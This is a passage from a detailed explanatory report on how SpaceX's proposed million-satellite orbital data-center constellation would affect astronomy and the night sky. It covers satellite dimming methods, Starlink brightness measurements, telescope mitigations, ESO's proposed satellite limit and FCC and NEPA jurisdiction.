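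An operator can also turn the whole satellite so that its flat surfaces are edge-on to the Sun and catch little light. SpaceX did this with VisorSats and V1.5 satellites while they climbed to their operating orbits, and *The Brightness of Starlink Mini Satellites During Orbit-Raising* (2024) reports that it made them 90 percent fainter after adjusting for distance. A data center could probably do the same while climbing, since its computers would not yet need full power. Once it starts operating, it has to keep its array facing the Sun.

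The radiators can stay edge-on to the Sun, but they may still be too bright. A white radiator of 110 square meters that leans 5 degrees into the sunlight catches only 9 percent of the light it would receive face-on. Yet the flat-panel formula gives it a magnitude of about 2.5 for an observer 1,000 km away who sees the lit side at 45 degrees. To meet the IAU's limit from that angle, the radiator would have to stay edge-on to within a twentieth of a degree, a tenth of the Sun's apparent width. No operator could rely on aim alone for that, so SpaceX would have to shade the radiator with the array or some other part. The shade would block some of the radiator's view of cold space and make cooling less effective. Jangid and colleagues let their simulated radiator wobble by 5 degrees and found that it brightened satellites over a wide range of viewing angles.

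### Tilting the solar array

Most of a data-center satellite's area is solar array. Turning the array away from the Sun reduces its power according to the cosine rule:

P = P₀ cos θ

P₀ is the power when the array faces the Sun directly, and θ is the array's tilt from that position. At 20 degrees, the cosine is 0.94, so the satellite loses 6 percent of its power.

According to BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*, AI1 would have a 150-kilowatt array that generates 250 watts per square meter. That implies an area of 600 square meters, somewhat less than the May letter suggested. The table applies the cosine rule to this array.

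| Tilt from the Sun | Power lost | Extra array needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2 kW (1.5%) | 9 m² |
| 20° | 9 kW (6%) | 39 m² |
| 30° | 20 kW (13%) | 93 m² |
| 45° | 44 kW (29%) | 249 m² |
| 60° | 75 kW (50%) | 600 m² |

Tilting the arrays of a million satellites by 20 degrees would reduce their combined power by 9 gigawatts. But AI1 may have some power to spare. Quartz (2026) reported that its computers would draw 120 kilowatts on average, and the array would still supply that much at a tilt of 37 degrees. At that angle, though, no power would be left for peak computing or other equipment, or to offset the gradual aging of the cells.

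The direction of the tilt matters as much as its size. Consider a satellite overhead when the Sun is 20 degrees below the horizon. If the array faces the Sun exactly, the observer is 70 degrees from the direction it faces and sees the lit side at a slant. The two cosines in the flat-panel formula, the Sun's first and then the observer's, give:

- **Facing the Sun:** cos 0° × cos 70° = 0.34
- **Tilted 20 degrees toward the ground:** cos 20° × cos 50° = 0.60
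- **Tilted 20 degrees away from the ground:** cos 20° × cos 90° = 0

Tilting the array toward the ground makes it almost twice as bright as when it faces the Sun. Tilting it away from the ground turns it edge-on to the observer and sends the mirror reflection out into space. Either tilt reduces its power by 6 percent.

Jangid and colleagues assumed that the arrays tilt toward the ground. If SpaceX tilts them the other way, they could be considerably fainter than in that model. The difference would be greatest for satellites in the dawn-dusk rings, because people who see a ring after sunset are usually looking toward the Sun's side of the sky and so see the backs of the arrays. A dark back would then matter more than a large tilt.

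Tilting is less effective for satellites on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. If the angle at the satellite between the Sun and the observer is 40 degrees, the array would have to tilt by 50 degrees to hide its lit side, which would reduce its power by 36 percent. Many satellites in SpaceX's inclined orbits would appear in that part of the sky early in the evening. These satellites could limit the tilting to the time they spend over the twilight zone, but satellites in the rings are always above that zone, so they would lose the power permanently.

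Operators can also steer glints away from a particular observatory. Jangid and colleagues expect that this could prevent many of the brightest streaks at Rubin without changing the constellation's size or altitude. But each operator would have to arrange this separately with each observatory, and it could send more glints to other telescopes. The ordinary reflections near magnitude 6, which account for most of the streaks in their simulation, would also remain.

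### Mirror films and dark coatings

Mirror-like films keep the light a satellite reflects in a narrow beam, which the operator can direct away from Earth, but they do not reduce the amount of light reflected. Futurism reports that SpaceX has used both mirror film and black paint on Starlinks without fully solving the problem.

A perfectly flat and level mirror on the side of a satellite that faces Earth never reflects the Sun to anyone on the ground. The satellite is in sunlight only when the Sun is above the edge of Earth as seen from orbit. The mirror sends the light out on the opposite side at the same angle below the horizontal, so the reflected beam also passes above the edge of Earth.

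The margin for error becomes very small as the satellite nears Earth's shadow. From an altitude of 1,000 km, the edge of Earth is 30 degrees below the horizontal. When the Sun is 25 degrees below the horizontal, the reflected beam misses Earth by 5 degrees. Tilting a mirror turns its beam by twice the angle of the tilt, so a tilt of 2.5 degrees in the wrong direction would bring the beam to the ground.

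Measurements in Ontario suggest that flat surfaces produce glints. Rayworth and colleagues found that bright Starlink passes were unusually concentrated at phase angles near 115 degrees, where the researchers expect mirror-like reflection. They think the satellites' large flat antennas are the likely cause, but could not rule out the satellites' orientation. They conclude that operators must control large flat surfaces as well as darken them, because dark coatings mainly reduce diffuse light.

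Dark coatings also heat a satellite, because they absorb more sunlight. A flat surface that faces the Sun and can lose heat only from its front would settle at about −3 °C if it absorbed 20 percent of the sunlight, as white paint does. If it absorbed 95 percent, as black paint does, it would settle at about 126 °C. A black radiator of 110 square meters that turned to face the Sun would absorb about 142 kilowatts, which is more heat than the computers it is supposed to cool would produce.

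A radiator that stays in the shade can be painted black with little effect on its cooling, since black paint emits infrared about as well as white paint. Black paint would also dim the radiator that leans 5 degrees into the sunlight, from magnitude 2.5 to about 5.7, but it would raise the absorbed heat from about 1 kilowatt to 12, a tenth of the computers' average output. The radiator alone would still be brighter than the IAU's limit.

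Neither method would dim the front of the solar array much. The cells are already dark because they have to absorb sunlight, and an opaque mirror film would stop them from working. Paint and film on the body and radiators would not dim the array, and those parts make up only 100 of the satellite's 800 square meters in SpaceX's May design.

### Starlink's record

The first Starlinks, launched in 2019, were easily visible without a telescope. *Assessment of Brightness Mitigation Practices for Starlink Satellites* (2023) gives a typical magnitude of 4.6 for that model at 550 km, based on an early set of 830 observations. It also lists eight flares from satellites that were still climbing, which ranged from magnitude −3 to −8, with the brightest far brighter than Venus.

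The table gives the averages that Mallama and Cole published in 2025. They are based on anywhere from 268 measurements, for V1.5, to 80,000, for OneWeb. The last column compares the average magnitude with the IAU's limit for the satellite's altitude.

| Satellite | Altitude | Average magnitude as observed | Average at a distance of 1,000 km | Brightness relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
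| Starlink V1.0 | 550 km | 5.05 | 5.89 | 6.0 times |
| Starlink VisorSat | 550 km | 6.43 | 7.21 | 1.7 times |
| Starlink V1.5 | 550 km | 5.67 | 6.34 | 3.4 times |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 550 km | 6.36 | 7.22 | 1.8 times |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 485 km | 6.24 | 7.15 | 2.0 times |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 450 km | 5.97 | 7.15 | 2.6 times |
| Starlink V2 Mini, Direct-to-Cell | 350 km | 5.16 | 6.47 | 5.4 times |
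| OneWeb | 1,200 km | 7.85 | 7.05 | 1.0 times |
| AST SpaceMobile BlueBird | 500 km | 3.30 | 3.77 | 30 times |

SpaceX has had its greatest success with the V2 Mini, which is more than four times as large as the first-generation Starlinks but less than a third as bright at the same distance. SpaceX thus reduced the light per square meter by a factor of about 14. Tyson, the Rubin physicist, said in June that SpaceX ["has set the standard"] for dimming satellites, although problems remain.

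However, no Starlink model in the table meets the limit on average. The V2 Mini narrowly met it in measurements made soon after its first launches. *Starlink Generation 2 Mini Satellites* (2023) reported an average magnitude of 7.06 for satellites in their dimmed working mode at their operating altitude. By 2025, with thousands more measurements, the average for Minis at 550 km was 6.36, nearly twice as bright, so the first measurements of a new design can evidently underestimate its brightness.

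Some newer Starlink satellites have reversed earlier progress on dimming. The Direct-to-Cell satellites, which connect to ordinary mobile phones, look almost as bright as the original Starlinks. This is partly because they orbit low, but they are also twice as bright as other Minis at the same distance. The newer Minis reflect about as much light as earlier ones but look brighter because they fly lower.

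Satellites can also brighten with time. Mallama analyzed 317,224 measurements of 34 VisorSats and found that their brightness at a standard distance increased by 0.12 magnitudes a year, or about 0.6 magnitudes between 2021 and 2026. The trend is statistically significant at 3.1 standard deviations. V1.5 satellites may also have brightened, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. OneWeb satellites became about 0.4 magnitudes fainter over the same period.

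Nobody knows what caused these changes. Mallama asked SpaceX and Eutelsat, which operates OneWeb, but their answers did not settle the question. Aging materials do not seem to explain the OneWeb trend, because satellites launched in October 2024 were about as bright as ones launched before 2022. A data center would work for about five years. If it brightened as VisorSats did, SpaceX would have to make it 0.6 magnitudes fainter than the limit at launch to keep it within the limit for all of that time.

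### The effect of size and altitude

A larger satellite has more surface to reflect light, but its brightness limit stays the same. The amount of light it may reflect per square meter therefore falls as its area grows. Altitude has the opposite effect, since the limit is easier to meet in a higher orbit even though it is stricter there. Above 550 km, the permitted light per square meter is proportional to

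h / A

where h is the satellite's altitude and A is its area.

A V2 Mini has about 105 square meters of solar panel. To exceed the brightness limit by no more than a Mini does, a data center of 800 square meters at the same altitude would have to reflect only 13 percent as much light per square meter, or 24 percent as much at 1,000 km. Minis at 550 km are already 1.8 times as bright as the limit allows, so to meet it, SpaceX would have to reduce the light reflected per square meter from the Mini's level by the factors in the next table.

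| Satellite | Required improvement on the V2 Mini at 550 km | Required improvement at 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 800 m² | 14 times | 7.5 times |
| 1,500 m² | 26 times | 14 times |

These factors are only a rough guide, because they rest on the assumption that a data center has the same mix of surfaces as a Mini and include only the Mini's solar panel, not its body. Marcy makes a similar assumption when scaling up from today's satellites and warns that the structures will be brighter than calculated if their builders do less to dim them. Cowboy Space's design, at 3,870 to 4,800 square meters, would have to improve on the Mini by a factor of about 36 to 45 at 1,000 km.

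Size is the main obstacle to meeting the limit, but altitude also matters. A higher satellite stays in sunlight longer after dusk, so its operator has to keep it dim for more of the night. Satellites in the rings are nearly always above the twilight zone, so the dimming would have to work almost continuously.

### Is magnitude 7 within reach?

Rayworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, existing technology can make satellites dim enough. In their survey, OneWeb satellites exceeded the IAU's brightness limit on about 6 percent of possible passes, compared with about 25 percent for Starlink satellites.

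The percentages make compliance look better than it is. Rayworth and colleagues divided the number of passes their cameras recorded as too bright by the number of possible passes. The cameras began to miss satellites fainter than magnitude 6.15, so they missed many passes that were still brighter than the limit. Mallama and Cole found that about half of OneWeb measurements were brighter than the limit. For V2 Minis at 550 km, their average brightness and scatter imply that about five in six were.

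OneWeb is also a poor model for a data center. Its satellites are small, and at the same distance they are slightly brighter than V2 Minis. They come closer to meeting the limit because they fly at 1,200 km, where a satellite can reflect more light and still meet it. Rayworth and colleagues point out that other satellites at similar heights are much brighter, so OneWeb's design also helps. But this does not show that a satellite of 800 square meters can meet the limit.

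A better argument for optimism is that SpaceX has already made one improvement of about the required size. Reducing the light per square meter by another factor of 7.5 to 14 would bring an 800-square-meter satellite to the limit on average. SpaceX can also plan for low brightness from the start this time, whereas it added visors to a Starlink design already in orbit. In the dawn-dusk rings, the arrays' dark backs would naturally face most people who see them in the evening.

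Repeating that improvement will probably be harder because much of SpaceX's work on Starlink concerned the satellite's body, and a data center is mostly solar array. SpaceX would also have to keep a 70-meter structure precisely aligned for years. The 1,500-square-meter design would need nearly twice the improvement. BlueBird satellites, which are already in orbit and have very large flat antennas, are about 30 times too bright on average. Boley and colleagues report that AST SpaceMobile, which operates the BlueBirds, does not intend to meet the IAU's recommendation and plans to look for ways to operate the satellites that reduce the harm.

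Boley and colleagues do not expect data-center operators to meet the limit without strong mandates, incentives and enforcement. Their judgment reflects the companies' motives as well as their engineering, because each measure reduces power or cooling, adds mass, or restricts how the satellite can point, while the benefit goes to other people.

On the present evidence, an average brightness near magnitude 7 looks possible for working satellites in the rings, but no company has achieved it with a satellite of this size. Keeping every satellite below the brightness limit at every angle and throughout its life is much less likely, because small alignment errors can undo several magnitudes of dimming.

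Dimming the satellites only partly would help stargazers more than astronomers. If SpaceX's satellites reflected as much light per square meter as the V2 Mini, an 800-square-meter satellite would average about magnitude 5.5 at an altitude of 1,000 km and 4.2 at 550 km. People in the suburbs would see few of the higher satellites but many of the lower ones, while people at dark sites would see both. A typical satellite at either altitude would still be bright enough to leave ghost trails in Rubin's images.

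## How much would fewer satellites, other orbits or telescope scheduling help?

Operators could also reduce the harm by launching fewer satellites or choosing other orbits, and astronomers could plan their observations around the satellites. For the Rubin Observatory, Jangid and colleagues simulated a smaller constellation and discussed most of the other options without simulating them.

### One satellite in ten

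Jangid and colleagues repeated their simulation with only every tenth satellite in each orbital plane, leaving 100,896 in all. That is still about seven times the 15,000 active satellites that ESO says are now in orbit.

| Result for Rubin | Full constellation | One tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit streaks per night | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Streaks brighter than magnitude 2, whole year | 229,000 | 21,000 |
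| Exposures that lose no pixels | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Exposures with a saturated streak | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Exposures with a satellite brighter than magnitude 2 | 0.68% | 0.64% |
| Average loss of pixels in twilight | 6.9% | 2.3% |
| Loss in the worst single exposure | 96% | 87% |

If nine in ten satellites were removed, Rubin would record a tenth as many streaks, but almost as many exposures would contain at least one. The median twilight exposure has about 100 streaks with the full constellation and would still have about 10. The researchers conclude that streaks would remain widespread throughout the year.

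They explain the remaining losses mainly by glints, because a single bright streak can dominate an exposure. But under their own masking rule, one satellite brighter than magnitude 2 spoils only about 8 percent of the camera's pixels. Crowding explains more. The 229,000 brightest streaks fall in about 730 exposures, roughly 310 in each, and the smaller constellation still leaves about 30 in each. If streaks fall at random, the share of pixels lost is

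L = 1 − e^(−Nf)

where N is the number of streaks and f is the share of the image that each one spoils. With f at 8 percent, 30 streaks spoil 91 percent of an image, close to the worst case in the smaller simulation, and 300 spoil practically all of it. An ordinary streak spoils about 0.2 percent, so 100 of them cost 18 percent of the pixels and 10 cost 2 percent. Launching fewer satellites therefore helps almost in proportion in ordinary exposures, but hardly at all in the few where very bright satellites crowd together.

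Over a whole year, Rubin would lose about 0.6 percent of its pixels to the smaller constellation, compared with slightly less than 2 percent for the full one. Neither figure includes the ghost trails of satellites fainter than magnitude 2, which could make the real losses much larger.

### How many satellites would match the stars?

The number of satellites visible without a telescope is proportional to the size of the constellation. In the matt-sphere model, Boley and colleagues count 79,000 SpaceX satellites brighter than magnitude 5 and more than 10 degrees above the horizon on a midwinter evening at latitude 30. The same part of the sky has 470 stars that bright. A constellation a tenth the size would still put 7,900 satellites there, about 17 for each of those stars.

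The modeled constellation has 1,198,120 satellites, so the number that would match the stars is

1,198,120 × 470 / 79,000 ≈ 7,100

That is fewer than the number of Starlink satellites now in orbit. If the satellites were five magnitudes fainter than the sphere, like the typical one in the Rubin study, it would take about 117,000 to match the stars. Dimming the satellites that much would help stargazers at dusk as much as cutting the constellation to a sixteenth of its size.

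Hainaut, who assumed fainter satellites and no rings, expects close to 2,000 of a million satellites to be in view from a dark site an hour after sunset, even if they are only slightly brighter than recommended. With a tenth as many satellites, about 200 would be in view, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 stars.

Fewer satellites would help much less if each one were larger. SpaceX could fit the same computing power into 100,000 satellites with ten times the area, but each would be 2.5 magnitudes brighter, and more of them would saturate Rubin's camera. If the design stayed the same, a tenth of the satellites would provide a tenth of the computing power, about 12 gigawatts instead of 120. Betty Kioko, who coordinates ESO's response to satellite proposals, argued in an ESO blog post that "far fewer satellites" could do the same work. That may be true of internet constellations, some of which duplicate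 each other, but not of data centers with a fixed design.

### Will SpaceX launch a million?

Companies often apply for far more satellites than they launch. In *One million (paper) satellites*, Falle, Wright and colleagues (2023) examined filings with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Between 2017 and 2022, governments filed plans for over one million satellites in more than 300 constellations. That was more than 115 times the number of satellites then operating. Rwanda filed the largest constellation, with 337,320 satellites.

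Falle and colleagues think that many of these satellites will probably never fly. Some projects run out of money or meet engineering problems. A company may also file for more satellites than it needs because it wants to attract investors, sell the rights later or reserve frequencies it might want. In 2019, the ITU began requiring operators to launch set portions of a constellation by certain dates, but governments filed plans for more than 900,000 satellites after that.

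SpaceX's record also suggests that the final number of satellites will be smaller. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, the company plans 42,000 Starlinks and has about a quarter of them in orbit after seven years of launches. The FCC had authorized 15,000 second-generation Starlinks by early 2026 and did not grant SpaceX's request for more, but it approved the full million satellites for Starmind.

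Launch capacity is another reason for doubt. Replacing a million three-ton satellites every five years would require launching 600,000 tons a year. A rocket that carried 100 tons, about what SpaceX intends for Starship, would have to fly 16 times a day. A tenth of the constellation would need 11 flights a week, which is ambitious but much easier to imagine.

The first satellite of a constellation can launch up to seven years after the ITU filing, so Falle expected, in *Over 1 million satellites could be headed to Earth orbit*, that separating the serious plans from the rest might take ten years. The smaller simulation may be more relevant for Rubin, because the FCC requires only a tenth of Starmind to be deployed by November 2035, near the end of the observatory's ten-year survey.

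### Lower orbits

The IAU recommends that operators keep satellites below 600 km, where they enter Earth's shadow sooner after dusk. Boley and colleagues call this a compromise, because lower satellites look brighter, which makes the IAU's brightness limit harder to meet. The recommendation also does little for people at high latitudes in summer, when even low satellites can remain lit all night.

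Lowering a dawn-dusk ring would bring only a modest benefit because the satellites never leave the twilight zone. At latitude 30, a ring at 550 km would set about 35 minutes earlier than one at 1,000 km. In midwinter, that would cut the ring's time in a fully dark evening sky by roughly a third.

Data-center operators want higher orbits to get more sunlight, but the gain is small unless they go above about 1,400 km, where a dawn-dusk ring never enters Earth's shadow. Around one solstice, a satellite in SpaceX's lowest ring would spend up to about 20 minutes of each 96-minute orbit in shadow, compared with up to 13 minutes of a 105-minute orbit at 1,000 km. Over a year, the lower satellite would lose about 4 percent of its sunlight and the higher one 1 or 2 percent. SpaceX's inclined satellites also gain little from height, spending up to 37 percent of each orbit in shadow at 550 km and up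 to 33 percent at 1,000 km.

Crowding and air resistance are probably stronger reasons to go higher. A million satellites would be hard to fit safely below 600 km alongside thousands of Starlinks. Jangid and colleagues note that the thin air at lower altitudes slows satellites down, so operators would have to correct their orbits and replace them more often. More launches would also put more satellites in transit, when they can be harder to keep dim.

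Jangid and colleagues expect lower orbits to make the middle of the night darker but not to solve Rubin's problem, because huge numbers of satellites would still cross the telescope's field of view. In the middle of the night, many of them would be in Earth's shadow and leave no streak, so this objection applies mainly to twilight, when satellites at any of these heights are sunlit. The FCC's approval covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 km, according to Szondy, so SpaceX can put most of its satellites above the recommended height.

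SpaceX could also launch only one of its two groups of satellites. Jangid and colleagues found that the sun-synchronous half alone would still be a severe problem, because those satellites stay lit longest and cause a disproportionate share of the streaks. Launching only the inclined half would avoid the rings, but those satellites pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit, which defeats much of the purpose of putting data centers in space.

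### Narrow or wide rings

If SpaceX and Blue Origin build rings of satellites, narrow rings would be better for astronomers. The satellites in Boley and colleagues' tight rings stay in predictable arcs, so a telescope can point at the sky between the arcs. Boley and colleagues consider it impractical to avoid the satellites in the relaxed version, which covers nearly the whole sky.

Narrow rings have drawbacks too. They put more satellites into each part of the sky they cross, and the satellites' light still scatters into the gaps. Operators may also prefer to spread their orbits to manage traffic. If several companies build narrow rings at different angles, the rings could fill each other's gaps. Cowboy Space's ring, for example, would follow SpaceX's across the evening sky 48 minutes later.

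For the same reasons, Boley and colleagues do not recommend a single ring instead of two crossing ones. A single ring covers less of the sky but is denser. They conclude that limiting the number of data centers is the only clear way to reduce the effect on the sky.

### Choosing where and when to observe

Astronomers can avoid some satellites by choosing where to point. In the evening, Earth's shadow rises in the east, so satellites there go dark first. In Hainaut's simulation of a million magnitude-7 satellites, soon after full night begins, the narrow-field FORS2 camera loses 6 percent of its field when pointed overhead and 16 percent when pointed low in the Sun's direction. Later in the night, losses reach 28 percent at the edges of the band of inclined orbits, where satellites bunch together.

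Jangid and colleagues suggest that Rubin point east in evening twilight and west in morning twilight. They think this could substantially reduce the number of streaks, but they did not simulate it. The main drawback is that it would hamper the search for asteroids near the Sun, which requires pointing in the opposite direction. Observing less in twilight would also hamper that search.

Neither of the two versions of Rubin's schedule that were compared takes satellites into account. The newer version allows more time for maintenance and includes about 10 percent fewer exposures. It lowers the average twilight loss from 7.7 to 6.9 percent, but it also places more exposures in twilight, and the share of exposures with a satellite brighter than magnitude 2 rises from 0.38 to 0.68 percent. Scheduling can therefore noticeably raise or lower the losses, and a schedule designed around satellites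 might help more. Since the brightest streaks fall in fewer than 1 percent of exposures, avoiding only the directions where they appear would prevent some of the worst damage.

Avoiding individual satellites is much harder. SpaceX shares predictions of where its satellites will be, and with accurate predictions a telescope can wait a few seconds or choose another field. Whether this works depends on how often a field is clear. Measurements of today's satellites from Ontario imply an average of 0.34 streaks per Rubin exposure in twilight, so if streaks fall at random, about 71 percent of exposures would be clear. With an average of 10, about what a tenth of SpaceX's constellation would cause, only one exposure in 22,000 would be clear, and with 100, practically none would be. Jangid and colleagues left this method out of their study because they consider it viable for at most a few thousand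 bright satellites.

### Shutters, shorter exposures and masks

Astronomers are also developing fast shutters that could close briefly as a satellite passes. These would suit cameras with a narrow field of view. A satellite crosses the FORS2 field in about a quarter of a second, and a five-minute exposure would have 4 to 12 crossings. Closing the shutter for one second at each would block 1 to 4 percent of the light, whereas the streaks would otherwise spoil 6 to 16 percent of the field. Astronomers would have to predict each crossing to within a fraction of a second. On Rubin, such a shutter could hardly ever open, because at Hainaut's satellite densities the camera's field would contain about 6 satellites at any moment when pointed overhead and 15 when pointed low toward the Sun.

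Shorter exposures would limit the damage from each streak. If astronomers replace one five-minute exposure with ten of 30 seconds, a streak spoils its strip of sky in only one of the ten images. But the camera must read out each image, which takes time and adds noise. Rubin's camera takes about two seconds, so splitting every 30-second exposure in two would use up about 6 percent of the observing time. At best it would halve the twilight loss of 6.9 percent, so Rubin would lose more than it gained. The streaks would also be just as bright, because a satellite crosses each pixel in a tiny fraction of a second however long the exposure lasts. Rubin has moved to longer exposures, from 15 to 30 seconds.

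Masking a streak does not recover the data behind it. Rubin's software leaves streaks out of combined images. It also removes streaks and trails of glints before it searches for objects that have moved or changed. Researchers are still working on how well it finds faint streaks. Jangid and colleagues write that software can at best keep an accurate record of which data to discard.

### ESO's proposed limit

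In July 2026, ESO proposed a limit of 100,000 satellites in orbit, all of them too faint to see with the naked eye from a dark site. The limit covers all operators' satellites, including those already in orbit. "This is not a hard number," Hainaut said, adding that he would prefer 50,000.

The limit is based on the observing time that observatories already accept losing. ESO's Very Large Telescope loses up to about 3 percent of its time to equipment failures. ESO could reduce this with more maintenance, but it considers 3 percent a good balance between spending on maintenance and losing observations. Hainaut therefore treats 3 percent as the most time that should be lost to satellites. He varied the number and brightness of satellites in a mix of planned communications constellations, including Starlink, to find where the harm becomes too great.

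| Magnitude at 550 km | Most satellites in orbit | Harm the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 100,000 | cameras lose 3% of their field |
| 6 | about 2,000 | Rubin loses 3% of its field |
| 5 | a few hundred | Rubin loses 3% of its field |
| 2 | about 1,000 | the sky becomes 1% brighter |
| −4 | a few tens | the sky becomes 1% brighter |

The allowed number of satellites falls by a factor of 50 from magnitude 7 to magnitude 6 because brighter satellites leave ghost trails in Rubin's images. The limits for magnitudes 2 and −4 are based only on sky brightness, so Rubin would need stricter ones.

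The limit of 100,000 looks cautious for an ordinary camera. Scaled down to 100,000 satellites of magnitude 7, Hainaut's SpaceX simulation implies that FORS2 would lose about 0.6 percent of its field when pointed overhead and 1.6 percent when pointed low toward the Sun. Losses would approach 3 percent only in the worst direction. The limit for magnitude 6 also depends on the orbits. Hainaut finds that Rubin would lose 30 percent of its field to 20,000 satellites of that brightness, but his table for SpaceX's orbits implies a loss of only 1 to 3 percent. The first figure is probably higher because many of the communications satellites behind it fly lower and look brighter. Both Rubin figures assume 15-second exposures, and Rubin's exposures are now longer, so the losses would be higher.

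Hainaut also suggested that fewer than 10 satellites brighter than magnitude 7 should be in the sky at one time, according to Jain in *The night sky could get three times brighter as new satellites launch*. Today's satellites already exceed that limit, since the Ontario measurements suggest that a person at a dark site could see roughly 140 at once in the hours after sunset.

Other proposals also tie the number of satellites allowed to their brightness. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Paper calls for satellite ceiling linked to brightness* (2026) describes one by Arjuna Sathiaseelan, a visiting fellow at the school. The American Astronomical Society told the FCC that magnitude 7 "should not be misconstrued as a threshold" below which hundreds of thousands of satellites would do no harm. Hainaut's results support that warning, because a million satellites of magnitude 7 would still cause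 FORS2 losses of two to five times his 3 percent budget in the directions he tabulated.

A limit on the total number of satellites would affect every operator. SpaceX's planned 42,000 Starlinks would use up nearly half of that limit before any data centers were launched. Hainaut cites a list of 33 large constellations with 1,766,623 planned satellites. If operators launched one in ten of them, about 177,000 would be in orbit.

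## Who can require the companies to protect the night sky?

American companies need an FCC license for their satellites to use radio, so the FCC is the obvious candidate to limit the satellites' number or brightness. But when it approved SpaceX's data centers in November, the FCC held that any effects on astronomy or the environment are outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*.

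### What the FCC approved

The approval of 25 November covers up to one million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km, in six combinations of altitude and inclination. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, the license lasts 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, and SpaceX must meet four deadlines. The last column of the table shows how many satellites a day, not counting replacements, SpaceX would have to add to meet each deadline if it had only just met the previous one.

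| Deadline | Satellites required | Satellites added per day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

The intervals match the ITU's schedule for large constellations, which is meant to stop companies from holding frequencies that others want to use. Such deadlines work against protecting the night sky because they give SpaceX a reason to launch more satellites sooner.

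The other conditions mostly concern radio. SpaceX may use two frequency bands, and only for backup and emergency control of its satellites. If its transmissions cause documented harmful interference, it must stop transmitting immediately until it has fixed the problem. Telescope operators have no comparable remedy if their images are full of satellite streaks.

The FCC postponed its decision on SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites in ways other than letting them burn up in the atmosphere. If the FCC approves the request and SpaceX leaves dead satellites in orbit around Earth, they will keep reflecting sunlight with nobody steering them.

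The FCC was more cautious about Starlink. SpaceX applied to launch 29,988 second-generation Starlink satellites, and the FCC licensed 7,500 in 2022 and another 7,500 in January 2026. It put off a decision on the remaining 14,988, which SatNews (2026) reported were meant for orbits above 600 km. Whatever the FCC's reasons, the delay kept thousands of satellites out of the orbits where they would stay sunlit longest after dusk. Ten months later, the FCC allowed SpaceX to fly data centers as high as 1,002 km.

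### How the FCC treats astronomy

In its Starlink order, the FCC (2022) devoted a section to the effects on astronomers and on people who watch the night sky. It required SpaceX to seek an agreement with the National Science Foundation (NSF) on protecting optical astronomy, and to report every year on what it had done to dim its satellites. SpaceX and the NSF signed an agreement in January 2023 that included magnitude 7 as a goal. The FCC did not require SpaceX to reach a particular brightness, and most Starlinks are still brighter than the goal.

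The FCC took a narrower view in July 2026, when its *Order and Authorization* (2026) licensed Reflect Orbital's first test mirror. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the agency took the position that shielding optical telescopes falls outside its rules, and it declined to weigh the objections. Even so, the license includes a commitment by the company to coordinate with NASA and the NSF. So the FCC can use a license to require a company to consult astronomers, even while disclaiming responsibility for astronomy. Published accounts of the Starmind approval do not mention such a duty, so it is unclear whether SpaceX has to coordinate with the NSF over its data centers.

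The FCC may have the power to do more. By law it may grant a license when doing so serves the "public convenience, interest, or necessity", and opponents of the data centers argue that this standard covers the night sky. The environmental groups' petition, which Earthjustice has published, relies on that standard and on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, under which the use of space is "the province of all mankind".

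The FCC's rules on space debris give the opponents some support. Since 2004 the FCC has required satellite companies to limit debris, although debris is not a radio matter. An applicant whose satellite will not burn up completely has to certify that the risk of falling pieces hitting someone is below 1 in 10,000. However, the FCC justified these rules by the danger of debris to satellite services, which do use radio. Reflected sunlight doesn't endanger those services, so a firm brightness limit would be easier for SpaceX to challenge in court. A condition that SpaceX accepted in its license, as it did with the NSF agreement, would be much safer legally.

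The FCC's authority over these satellites is also rather weak. It depends on their backup radios, because the laser links don't need an FCC license.

No other American agency limits the brightness of satellites either. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and controlled reentries, but not how bright a satellite may be in orbit. After the approval, the American Astronomical Society said that the FCC must consider optical and infrared astronomy "in the absence of another licensing agency" able to do so. Congress could make the FCC or another body responsible for limiting brightness.

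### Does environmental law apply?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major federal actions" before taking them. Depending on the likely effects, an agency prepares a short environmental assessment or a full environmental impact statement. It can also use a categorical exclusion, which exempts from study a class of actions it finds normally harmless.

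NEPA governs only procedure. An agency that has studied a harmful effect may still approve the project, so opponents could win the argument over NEPA without making any satellite dimmer. But they could gain information, because a proper study would need the design details that astronomers lack for their forecasts.

For decades the FCC excluded nearly everything it licensed from environmental review, with a short list of exceptions such as structures in wildlife preserves and those with high-intensity white lights in residential neighborhoods. Its rules therefore already treated visible light from towers reaching people's homes as an environmental effect. Anyone could also petition for an assessment by arguing that some other project might have a significant effect. In the six months to January 2025, only 51 of 6,452 applications to register a tower needed an assessment, and no FCC action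 has ever needed a full impact statement, according to the agency's draft order *Modernizing the Commission’s National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), published on 9 September.

The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had already questioned whether the exclusion suited large constellations. Its 2022 report *Satellite Licensing* recommended that the FCC review this question and document its conclusions.

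SpaceX's application reopened the dispute. In its March reply to objectors, SpaceX argued that NEPA does not apply in space and that the exclusion covers satellite licensing anyway. It also expected computing in orbit to have a "significantly reduced environmental impact" compared with data centers on the ground. The think tank TechFreedom (2025) had argued six months earlier that NEPA does not apply in space. It reasoned that when Congress wants a law to apply there, it writes that into the law, as it has done several times but did not do in NEPA.

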